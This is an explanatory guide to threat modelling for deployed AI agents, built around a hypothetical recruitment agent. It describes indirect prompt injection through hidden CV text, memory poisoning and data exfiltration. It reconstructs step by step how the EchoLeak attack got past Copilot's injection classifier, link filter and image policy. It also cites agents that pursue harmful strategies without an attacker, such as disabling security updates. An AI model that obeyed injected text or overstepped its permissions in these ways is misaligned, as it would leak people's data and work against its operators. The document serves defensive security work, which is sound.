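# Threat modelling for deployed AI systems and AI agents

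## What threat modelling is and why AI agents change it

Threat modelling means working out how a system could cause harm before an attacker does, and deciding what to do about it. Software teams have done it for decades, usually by drawing a diagram of the system and reasoning in a structured way about how someone might abuse it. The resulting threat model is a written account of what the system does, how it could go wrong or be compromised, and what its owners do about those risks. AI agents, which choose their own steps and act through email, databases and other software, make this harder, partly because of how language models process text.

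A common starting point is the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, in which fifteen practitioners set down what they had learned. They define threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A representation can be as simple as a sketch of the system's parts and the data that moves between them. The practitioners then reduce the work to four questions, which Tufts University traces to a book by Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen. To see all four in use, suppose an online shop has a page where customers type in an order number and see what they bought and where the parcel went.

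The first question is "What are we working on?" The shop's team answers it by listing the system's users, parts, data and trust boundaries, as a University of Wisconsin course text describes. An *asset* is anything that has value to an organisation, according to a definition that ASPR, a US health preparedness agency, takes from the standards institute NIST. The shop's main asset is its order database, which contains every customer's home address. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or authority passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. There is one between the customer's browser and the shop's server, because anyone can type anything into the order field.

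Then the team asks "What can go wrong?" Brooklyn College's *Information Security* describes a *threat* as a scenario of potential harm. In this shop, the threat is that a stranger reads every customer's address. A *vulnerability*, according to NIST, is a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. The shop's vulnerability is that its server pastes whatever a visitor types straight into the command it sends to the database. A visitor who types a fragment of a database command instead of a number can get the database to run it. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

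The answer to "What are we going to do about it?" is a *control*, an action or tool that removes or reduces a vulnerability. The standard control here is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. To answer "Did we do a good enough job?", the team types hostile entries into the finished page, checks the results, and repeats the test when the page changes. The Manifesto favours continuous refinement over a single delivery and warns against "Admiration for the Problem", meaning analysis that never leads to a remedy.

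### How an agent works

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools. A tool is any function or outside service the agent can call, such as email, a database or a code runner. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe an agent as a large language model (LLM) with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

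In a hypothetical example, a company's recruitment agent reads emailed applications, compares each CV with the job requirements, looks up former employers on the web, records a score in the applicant database and invites the best candidates to interview.

An AI agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software around the model assembles a text prompt from the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the conversation so far. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

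Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent given the small task of fixing the failing tests for one program file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the program file and the test file, edits the program, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Nobody specified that sequence in advance, and a long task can take hundreds of calls.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the loop into one line:

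$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $a_t$ is the action it produces at step $t$. The action depends on the user's prompt $p$, the record $Tr_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and the memory $M_t$. The sign ∼ means that the model samples the action, so identical inputs can lead to different actions. Everything to the right of the bar can influence the agent's next action, and much of it comes from strangers. When the recruitment agent opens a CV or a web page, the text goes into $Tr$ and stays there for later steps.

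An agent's memory can be short-term or long-term. Short-term memory is the growing record the agent keeps within a session. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so Bolin's agent replaces the record with a condensed version when it gets too long. Long-term, or persistent, memory is information an agent stores and reads back in later sessions. The recruitment agent might store that one hiring manager cares about laboratory experience, and apply that to next month's vacancy without anyone repeating it.

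### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes its cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the system and types the hostile instruction. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a service agent to disregard its operator's rules and explain a confidential pricing method. They distinguish this from jailbreaking, where the user wants something the model should refuse to everyone, such as instructions for a weapon. The pricing method is different because some users, such as an internal auditor, might be entitled to see it.

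Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, email or document. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system. A candidate puts invisible text into a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the system follows the instruction when it should only have assessed the CV. The candidate needs only an address to send the CV to, not an account or access to the system.

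Indirect injection is hard to define precisely because outside content is full of instructions that an agent ought to follow, such as the oven temperature in a recipe or an applicant's request for a reply to a private address. A filter that blocked every outside instruction would also make the agent useless. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect injection only if it came from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

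The two conditions miss some violations, though. The same paper describes a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which payment method to use, and counts this as a violation even though the purchase serves the task and the paper's own formal rule would allow it. The doctored CV is nearly the same, because the recruiter wanted a score recorded and the attacker changed only the number.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

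The online shop could repair its order page because a database handles commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. The software turns the whole prompt, including the operator's rules, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV, into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Tokens are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words.

Developers use tags to mark which text in a model's input comes from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some roles priority over others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely the model's internal representation of a role follows the tag. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could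 learn only the effect of the tag. When applied to injected text, they identified the role that the text imitated rather than the role in its tag.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion measured lowest to 70% where it measured highest. That result is only a correlation, but in a related experiment the researchers reworded attack texts to keep the argument and remove the imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the imitated style makes the attacks succeed.

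Telephone companies once had a similar problem with callers who whistled control tones into the line. The whistling stopped working once the companies moved the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*).

Some researchers are trying to build a comparable separation into language models. An ordinary model gives a word the same internal representation whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture so that data gets a rotated representation from the first layer onward. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training, but the improvement does not guarantee separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (June 2026) still treated the separation as a research direction, and judged that delimiters, role labels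 and written warnings do not create a hard security boundary.

Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injection either because it identifies the source of the text or because it was trained on similar attacks, and the second kind of resistance fails when the attack is new. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times.

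David C thinks prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection largely has been, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead of waiting for a cure. Recent developments make this somewhat urgent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The cases included an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another that used poisoned memory. By August, criminals were developing their own indirect injection tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

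### What this changes for the threat modeller

In the online shop, developers wrote every path from the order field to the database, and a patient reviewer can trace them all. In an agent, the model decides the application's control flow, including which call comes next. *Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, treats this as fundamental to an agent's autonomy. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model determines which tools to call, but the operator's settings determine whether those calls may run. Because the model chooses the sequence of calls, a threat model that covers only the expected one (open the CV, score it, send the invitation) will miss most of what could happen. It is safer to start, as David C does, by assuming that an attacker could get direct access to every tool the agent has, and asking what the worst result would be.

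Stored content also outlives the session. If a hostile CV gets the recruitment agent to save a false note about what a hiring manager wants, the note can distort the ranking of other candidates weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) explains why such attacks are hard to spot. Saving the note looks like a normal write to memory, and the damage begins with a normal read. No single session contains evidence of both, so a reviewer who examines one conversation at a time will find nothing wrong.

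An agent can also cause harm through steps it has permission to take. The recruitment agent is allowed to read applicants' files and to email applicants, so it can email one applicant's file to another. OWASP describes the same pattern, in which an agent retrieves sensitive data with one tool and places it in a response that the wrong person can see, even though each tool enforces its own restrictions correctly. Checking permissions one by one does not catch this, so someone has to check what they allow in combination.

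Web developers have long dealt with hostile text that sits in a database until a later visitor's browser runs it, so Chu goes too far in holding that threats of this kind have no direct analogue in traditional software security. The six agencies, by contrast, want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, since AI systems are still software running on hardware and networks. For most of the work they are right, and the four questions need no rewording. The difference is that the shop's team could fix its vulnerability with a parameterised query, while the recruitment agent's operators have no equivalent fix. When they model threats, they therefore have to assume that some injections will succeed and concentrate on what the agent can do afterwards.

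People also use AI to attack others, for example to write malware or automate phishing. Chu leaves that to a separate literature, and it is a different subject from the security of a deployed agent. The distinction depends on which system the attacker has subverted. A criminal who asks a chatbot for a phishing email is misusing AI, but one whose CV makes the recruitment agent send phishing emails from the company's address has attacked the agent, and that attack belongs in the company's threat model. Failures with no attacker belong there too. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid the restarts.

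## Mapping the system: components, permissions and possible attackers

A team that expects some injections to succeed needs to know what the agent could do afterwards, so it first lists the model, the memory stores, the tools, the outside services, every input the agent reads and the people its actions affect. It also lists credentials, the passwords and keys that let the agent into other systems. The team then draws how data moves between these parts and marks the trust boundaries.

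The threat modelling method in *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts even earlier, with the assets and the impact of harm to each one, and only then turns to the system's architecture. That order helps a team decide where to add detail. A recruitment agent's access to applicants' files warrants more detail than its access to a list of meeting rooms.

### Why the inventory comes first

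*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons as the provider's foundational task. The paper argues against starting with the type of agent, because most agents share one design, a language model that calls tools, and that design reveals little about the possible harm. An agent that summarises meeting notes and one that screens CVs can run on identical software, though EU law treats them very differently. The differences that matter are the field the agent works in, the actions it takes on outside systems, and whose rights those actions affect.

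Their own twelve-step compliance sequence doesn't quite follow this advice, since it puts legal classification at Step 2 and the full inventory at Step 9. The advice is better than the sequence because nobody can say which legal class an agent falls into without knowing what it does, and the security team needs the inventory anyway.

### The recruitment agent

The recruitment agent reads CVs, looks up former employers and records scores in the applicant database. It also ranks the applicants for each vacancy, keeps notes across sessions, sends email and books interviews in a calendar. Recruiters and hiring managers give it instructions through a chat window. The company rents the language model from an outside supplier. The agent signs in to everything with one service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. The typical HR agent that Nannini and colleagues describe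 has nearly the same duties and connections.

The agent has six tools: the mailbox, a web reader, the notes, the database, outgoing email and the calendar. Nannini and colleagues point out that $k$ tools used over $n$ steps allow up to $k^n$ paths. For six tools and ten steps that is $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, which is too many to review one by one. An inventory stays manageable because it records what each tool can do, not the order in which the agent calls them.

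### Two ways to draw the system

OWASP offers a reference architecture for a single agent, made up of the parts that a company deploys:

- the application that contains the agent
- the agent's own code, usually built on a ready-made framework
- one or more language models, local or remote
- the services the agent calls, from built-in functions to other companies' tools
- supporting stores, which hold long-term memory and any documents the agent searches for passages to add to its prompt

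A version for several agents adds the messages between them and, optionally, a coordinating agent.

This diagram of the recruitment agent clearly shows which parts the company runs and which it rents. But as OWASP notes, capabilities such as planning usually sit inside the agent's code rather than in separate parts, so the diagram has no box for the point at which a hostile CV changes what the agent does next.

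Christian Schneider, a security architect, divides the system by what happens in it. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, sets out five zones, and Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, gives each one a level of trust:

- **Input surfaces** are all the channels through which data enters the agent's context. They get no trust.
- **Planning and reasoning** is where the agent interprets its goal and selects tools. Instructions that turn up in the context get no trust here either.
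- **Tool execution** covers the calls themselves. Trust extends only to the current task.
- **Memory and state** gets uncertain trust, because earlier sessions or other users may have written what the agent now reads.
- **Inter-agent communication** gets as much trust as the worst input the other agent has read.

Every hand-off between zones is a trust boundary. Schneider describes a drawing that leaves these boundaries out as "a component diagram with optimism".

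The calendar service is one box in OWASP's architecture, but Schneider's zones separate its functions. The supplier's description of the calendar tool is an input, a booking is tool execution, and the calendar's reply is another input. A team that uses only OWASP's boxes could easily forget that the calendar sends text to the agent as well as receiving requests from it. However, the zones do not show who supplies the model or which framework the developers used, so Schneider checks the finished work against a separate list of architectural layers.

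Using both schemes is not much extra work for a system of this size. Neither scheme has a separate box or zone for credentials or affected people, so the team has to add them. The fifth zone is empty for now because the recruitment agent works alone, but it would be needed if the calendar supplier replaced its tool with an agent.

### The inventory

Trust levels are the hardest entries in the inventory to get right. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) separates trusted retrieval tools, which read data that the company's own system manages, from untrusted ones, which read data that outsiders can influence. An email program's contact list would be trusted under this rule. The rule works less well for the applicant database, because the company manages it but the agent copies text from CVs into it, and copying does not make that text safer. The inventory therefore records who can write to each source, which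 is not always the same as who owns it.

| Source | Who can write to it | What it can reach | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | HR systems administrators | Every step the agent takes | High |
| Requests in the chat window | Recruiters and hiring managers | Every tool, through the agent | Medium: known people, who may still misuse it |
| CVs and covering emails | Anyone with the address | The agent's context, and so every later step in the session | None |
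| Former employers' web pages | Whoever controls the page | The agent's context | None |
| Language model | Its supplier | The choice of every tool call | Too low to enforce permissions |
| Tool descriptions | Tool suppliers | The choice of tool and the data sent to it | None |
| Email and calendar services | Their suppliers, and anyone who answers a message or invitation | Any email address; interviewers' diaries | Limited to the current task |
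| Notes kept across sessions | The agent, after reading any of the above | Rankings in later sessions | Uncertain |
| Applicant database | Recruiters and the agent | Every applicant's file and score | Mixed: text from a CV stays untrusted |
| Service account | IT administrators | Mailbox, notes, database, email and calendar | High, so its key stays out of the prompt |

Most of the people the agent affects will never use it. The main group is applicants, who could miss out on a job or have their home address leaked. The agent also affects referees, whose names and telephone numbers often appear in CVs, and the interviewers whose diaries it changes.

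*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) treats data flow and control flow, which traditional threat models separate, as a single flow, because agents cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Any arrow that carries text towards the model on the recruitment agent's diagram could therefore also carry a command.

Suppose the agent opens a CV. The text crosses a trust boundary when it moves from the mailbox into the agent's context. The agent then reads a former employer's web page, which brings in text from a second stranger. It writes a score to the database, saves a note about what the hiring manager seems to like, and emails an invitation. Each of these actions crosses another boundary, and so does reading the note back next month.

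Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and recorded the boundary through which an attack enters separately from the part of the system it affects. This matters here because a CV that enters through the mailbox could do damage in the database, the notes or somebody else's inbox. A diagram that marks a risk only at the mailbox would miss all of these.

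Schneider supplies questions for each boundary. Between planning and tools, for example, the team checks whether the agent's access covers only the current task. Between tools and memory, it checks whether unvalidated tool output can reach the persistent store. He says that any answer other than "yes" indicates a gap, but this rule doesn't fit the question about unvalidated output, where a "yes" indicates the gap.

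### Which attackers to assume

For each attacker, the team writes down what that person controls and probably knows. An outsider who can only supply content, such as a job applicant, controls the least. The applicant writes a CV and a covering email, might own a web page that the agent will look up, and can later reply to an invitation. The applicant cannot read the agent's instructions, but this gives only limited protection. Siu and colleagues assume that attackers may infer the current task from what the agent visibly does, and may know its standing instructions when the deployment is open source. An applicant could also apply twice under different names and compare the results.

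A malicious user, such as the hiring manager, has a login and controls the requests in the chat window and the feedback that the agent may save as notes. If the manager's own account can open only the files for one vacancy, but the agent's service account can open every file in the database, the manager could ask the agent for files that the manager's account can't open.

A tool's supplier writes its description and code and determines what it returns. The supplier also receives whatever the agent sends to the tool, which for the calendar includes applicants' names and interview times. An intruder in the supplier's systems gains the same control, so a tool from an honest supplier can still be used in an attack. OWASP's supply chain category also includes models, software libraries and the environments where developers build software.

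An insider, such as an HR systems administrator, could rewrite the standing instructions, edit the stored notes or use the service account's key without involving the agent. Defences against prompt injection don't stop someone who can bypass the agent, so the company has to rely on the access controls and logs it would need for any other sensitive database.

Finally, the agent can do harm without an attacker. OWASP lists agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input" as a separate threat. If a manager tells the recruitment agent to keep every interview slot full, it might invite unsuitable applicants or move bookings made for good reasons. Schneider recommends describing each agent as an unwanted user of the system and noting what it can access and which privileges it holds. He wants the description to cover both an agent that goes wrong by itself and one that somebody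 hijacks to act against its own user. He finds that teams tend to forget hijacked agents.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* compares the attackers that researchers assumed in 21 systems for controlling what agents may do. Researchers assumed a "benign but fallible agent" in ten of the systems, hostile third-party tools in six, and a hostile agent provider in one. The fallible agent is a good default because it also accounts for hostile content, since a CV can do harm only through what the agent does after reading it. A team that plans for the agent making any permitted call at the worst possible moment has therefore also planned for a hostile applicant. The team still needs separate entries for a calendar supplier that misuses data it received in a proper booking and for an administrator with the key.

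### How maps go wrong

The most basic failure is to leave an agent off the map entirely. In a survey commissioned by Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents (*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Another 32% kept records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a register within a year, 8% had none, and 9% were unsure.

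Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security and found that 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). This is consistent with the first survey, in which 53% had some kind of record, though "some kind" and "reliable" are different standards.

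A register can be incomplete. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, with funding from Token Security. While 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents, 82% had, in the previous year, discovered agents they hadn't known about. In its headline, the alliance claims that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents now, which is a stronger claim than the answers support. The unknown agents most often appeared in internal automation or scripting (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). At the recruitment company, an unknown agent could be a private CV-sorting assistant that a recruiter builds on a chatbot service and pastes applicants' files into.

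Security companies commissioned all three surveys and benefit from alarming results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A larger survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne covered 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Among those that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

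Tool descriptions are easy to leave off a diagram because they look like documentation. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which each tool has a written description of what it does. The agent reads these descriptions to choose a tool, so a supplier can use them to influence the agent before it calls any tool. Schneider counts descriptions as inputs for this reason. A supplier can also change a description after the company has approved it, so the inventory should record which version was reviewed.

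A map can also list an agent's tools correctly but get their permissions wrong. OWASP warns that agents may inherit excessive permissions from a user's session or a service account, and these don't appear in the agent's own settings. In the survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a human or another system. Mascellino reports that only 3% chose shared or inherited credentials as the description of how their organisation handles agent identity. The difference is probably due to the questions, since respondents in the majority only had to have seen agents inherit access sometimes.

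People's confidence is also a poor guide to their agents' permissions. In the same survey for Cequence, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set up their agents with least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its current task needs. For the recruitment agent, the safe way to fill in the service account's row is to sign in as that account and check what it can access.

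Even an accurate map goes out of date when someone connects a new tool. Some agents find and connect to tools while they run, and Nannini and colleagues warn that an assessment may then describe a set of tools the agent no longer uses. Agents that have been taken out of use can also cause problems. Mascellino reports that organisations had paused indefinitely or discontinued about 30% of agent pilots, and that many of these kept their credentials and access to live systems. If the recruitment company tried an earlier version of its agent last year, that version's service account may still have access to the applicant database.

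## Choosing a method and a threat list

A threat modelling method is a procedure for searching a system for threats, and a threat list is a catalogue of threats that other people have found. A team with only a list knows, for example, that attackers can poison an agent's memory, but not which of its own data flows would let them. If it has only a method, it must think of every kind of attack itself. The main methods for agents are STRIDE, PASTA, MAESTRO and scenarios with attack trees. The main lists come from OWASP and from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

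### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, define all six, and each has an equivalent in the data flow that carries a CV from the mailbox into the recruitment agent's context:

- Spoofing means impersonating a legitimate user or program. Someone applies in the name of a real candidate.
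- Tampering means modifying something without permission. An intruder in the mailbox alters a CV before the agent reads it.
- Repudiation means being able to deny an action. An applicant denies having sent a CV with hidden text, and the company kept no original.
- Information disclosure means obtaining private information. An eavesdropper reads CVs on their way to the agent.
- Denial of service means making a resource unavailable to its intended users. Someone sends thousands of fake CVs, and the agent never gets to the real ones.
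- Elevation of privilege means gaining access to protected resources. Hidden text in a CV gets the agent to open files that the applicant could never open.

In the standard procedure, the type of each element on the diagram determines which threat categories the team considers. For a person or system outside the company, these are spoofing and repudiation. For a data flow, they are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For a running program, the team considers all six categories. For each pairing of element and category, the analyst works through a tree of template threats and discards those that the team's stated assumptions rule out.

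Under these rules, a team can easily miss the doctored CV. It doesn't count as tampering with the data flow, because the applicant wrote it and it arrived unchanged. The team will find the threat only when it considers elevation of privilege for the agent itself, and only if somebody realises that plain text can give its author more access.

Some researchers have therefore rewritten the categories. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) counts jailbreaking as elevation of privilege and contaminating training data as tampering. It also marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram and adds attack trees. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) reinterprets each category for language models and scores each threat's severity for the system under review. A team using either version would be more likely to notice the doctored CV.

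### PASTA and MAESTRO

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, works through seven stages: business objectives, technical scope, the parts of the application, likely threats, vulnerabilities, simulated attacks, and the resulting business risk. The recruitment company might begin with the objective of filling vacancies without leaking applicants' data or ranking applicants unfairly. PASTA takes longer than STRIDE and needs people who know the business, but managers can see why each threat matters. OWASP considers both methods rooted in traditional security vulnerabilities, and wants practitioners to extend them or map them to AI.

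MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, Outcome. The team looks for threats in each of seven layers, which Schneider lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. For the recruitment agent, the rented model belongs under foundation models, the notes and applicant database under data operations, and the calendar supplier under the agent ecosystem. Working through the evaluation and observability layer would prompt the team to add the agent's logs, which are missing from the inventory in the previous section.

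OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, but did not use it to build its own threat list. OWASP's reasons are that full methodologies can put newcomers off, and that MAESTRO also covers conventional threats that other OWASP guides already address.

MAESTRO is the list of layers that Schneider keeps for the final check. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applied it to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE, PASTA and OWASP's list for language model applications cannot follow a threat through memory, planning and tools. But a team that fills in MAESTRO one layer at a time could still miss the connection when a threat crosses several layers, such as a hostile CV that changes an agent's notes and later causes it to send an email.

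### Scenarios and attack trees

Schneider's own method begins with a concrete attack. The team picks an entry point, such as a CV, and follows the hostile text through the five zones. At each step, the team considers what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what would happen if that control failed. To find goals worth examining, Schneider writes "evil user stories", which name an attacker, what they want and the resulting harm. One for the recruitment agent might be: "As an applicant, I want to read a rival's file, so that I can undercut their salary request."

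The most serious stories become attack trees. An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal into the steps that must all succeed and the alternatives for each. The rival's file could leak only if all four of these happened:

1. Hostile text enters the agent's context through a CV, a reply to an invitation or a former employer's web page.
2. The model follows the text.
3. The agent reads the rival's details in the applicant database or in its notes.
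4. The agent sends the details out by email, in a calendar invitation or inside a web address that it opens.

Removing the email tool would not prevent the leak, because step 4 has two other routes. Blocking the agent's access to rivals' details would prevent it, but the team would have to restrict both the database and the notes. When ranking the threats, teams can also assign numbers to each branch to compare controls.

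A tree makes this kind of reasoning easy to check, but it covers one goal at a time. If nobody writes a story about the calendar supplier, no tree will include it, so a list helps catch such omissions.

### The threat lists

OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, in version 1.1 of December 2025, describes 17 threats, with example scenarios and countermeasures for each. Six questions help a team to find the relevant ones:

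1. Does the agent decide its own steps? If so, the team considers manipulated goals, misaligned or deceptive behaviour, and actions that nobody can trace.
2. Does it rely on stored memory? This brings in memory poisoning and false information that builds on itself.
3. Does it act through tools or outside services? There are six threats here: tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, unexpected code execution, abuse of the protocols that connect agents and tools, and supply chain compromise.
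4. Does the system rely on authentication? The threat is that someone impersonates a user or an agent.
5. Does it need people to work effectively? Attackers might overwhelm human reviewers or use the agent to manipulate its users.
6. Does it use several agents that interact? The threats are poisoned messages, rogue agents, and people who exploit the way agents delegate to each other.

For the recruitment agent, the answers are yes to the first five questions and no to the sixth, which leaves 14 threats. The agent has no tool for running code, so the team can probably set aside one more. The team then needs a method for working out where the remaining 13 belong on the diagram.

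The 17 threats also overlap. If a CV causes the agent to send a malicious email in a recruiter's name, the attack could be filed under goal manipulation, tool misuse or impersonation, based on OWASP's scenarios. The number of entries in a threat model is therefore a poor measure of how thorough it is. The list leaves out ordinary web and database threats, for which OWASP refers readers to its other guides.

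OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list of the most critical risks. Schneider lists them as goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Schneider labels the steps of an attack tree with the risks' codes, ASI01 to ASI10, so that different teams use the same names.

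In May 2026 OWASP mapped the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. The mapping can help a company show an auditor why it has a particular control. But it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so a company could meet every requirement mapped to a risk and still be vulnerable to it.

MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It groups them by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it). *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) maps attacks on agents to both OWASP's categories and ATLAS. One ATLAS technique it cites is the self-replicating prompt, which can reinsert hostile instructions in session after session. ATLAS is most useful to security staff who already describe intrusions by tactic and technique. MITRE revises ATLAS, so a threat model that uses it should record the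 version.

| Name | Type | What it covers | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Method | Six kinds of threat to each element of a data flow diagram | Developers, including beginners, reviewing conventional parts such as logins and databases |
| PASTA | Method | Seven stages from business objectives to business risk | Organisations that must justify security spending and have time for a long exercise |
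| MAESTRO | Method | Seven layers, from the model to outside agents and services | Architects checking a complex or multi-agent system for gaps |
| Scenarios and attack trees | Method | One attacker's goal and the routes to it | Teams worried about a particular serious outcome |
| OWASP Threats and Mitigations | List | 17 agent threats, with scenarios and countermeasures | Teams building or securing an agent |
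| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | List | Ten critical agent risks | Teams that report to managers or auditors |
| MITRE ATLAS | List | Attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems of all kinds | Security operations staff and people who test systems by attacking them |

### EchoLeak

The usual argument for agent-specific methods is that reviewing components one by one misses attacks that combine several of them. The standard example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files and adding what it finds to the model's prompt. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the disclosure by Aim Security, which discovered the flaw.

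The attacker had no account and could only send an email to an employee. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything, but at some point had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The attack then had to get past four safeguards:

1. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions. The attacker phrased the email as an ordinary request to its human reader, so the classifier let it through. The email also told Copilot not to mention it in the answer.
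2. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker had it write a link whose web address contained the stolen data. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of the ways to write them.
3. A link still needed a click. The attacker therefore had Copilot write an image reference instead, because the employee's software fetched images automatically. A security policy blocked images from unapproved sites.
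4. The policy did allow a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The attacker sent the image request through that service, and the data went out with it.

Aim's researchers reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

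Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. That claim is too strong unless they mean the first that didn't require a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link for the user to click. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison considers EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

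### Did every component pass?

In Schneider's version of the case, a reviewer applies STRIDE to email ingestion, document retrieval, the model and the tool connectors in turn, and approves all four. Schneider concludes that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". The approvals are his illustration and don't come from a real review of Copilot.

Reddy and Gujral's account suggests that some components should have failed a security review. The link filter missed one way of writing links. The Teams service would fetch an address that an attacker supplied. This weakness, called server-side request forgery, was already on OWASP's 2021 list of the top ten web risks. A careful reviewer could have found either problem without knowing anything about agents.

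Schneider's case is stronger on severity. The gap in the filter looks minor if an attacker would first have to control Copilot's answer and then persuade someone to click. The Teams service looks fairly harmless if nobody expects the addresses it fetches to contain secrets. A reviewer could reasonably have given both a low priority. Only someone who followed the whole path would have seen that together they let a stranger steal a company's files by sending an email.

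STRIDE can still be useful. Schneider says that an attack like EchoLeak looks compliant when a team applies STRIDE to each component, but not when the team applies it to the attack path. He also accepts that STRIDE works for the component-oriented parts of a system. At the recruitment company, these include the database login, the mailbox settings and the storage of the service account's key. The team can review these parts with ordinary STRIDE and use scenarios for anything that starts with a stranger's text.

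Willison offers a much quicker check, which he calls the lethal trifecta. A system is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to hostile content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, and so does the recruitment agent. Because the recruitment agent can send email, an attacker wouldn't need the image trick.

### How many threats people find

Most of the experiments concern STRIDE, and most participants were students. Researchers usually report precision (the share of reported threats that are correct) and recall (the share of actual threats that the team found).

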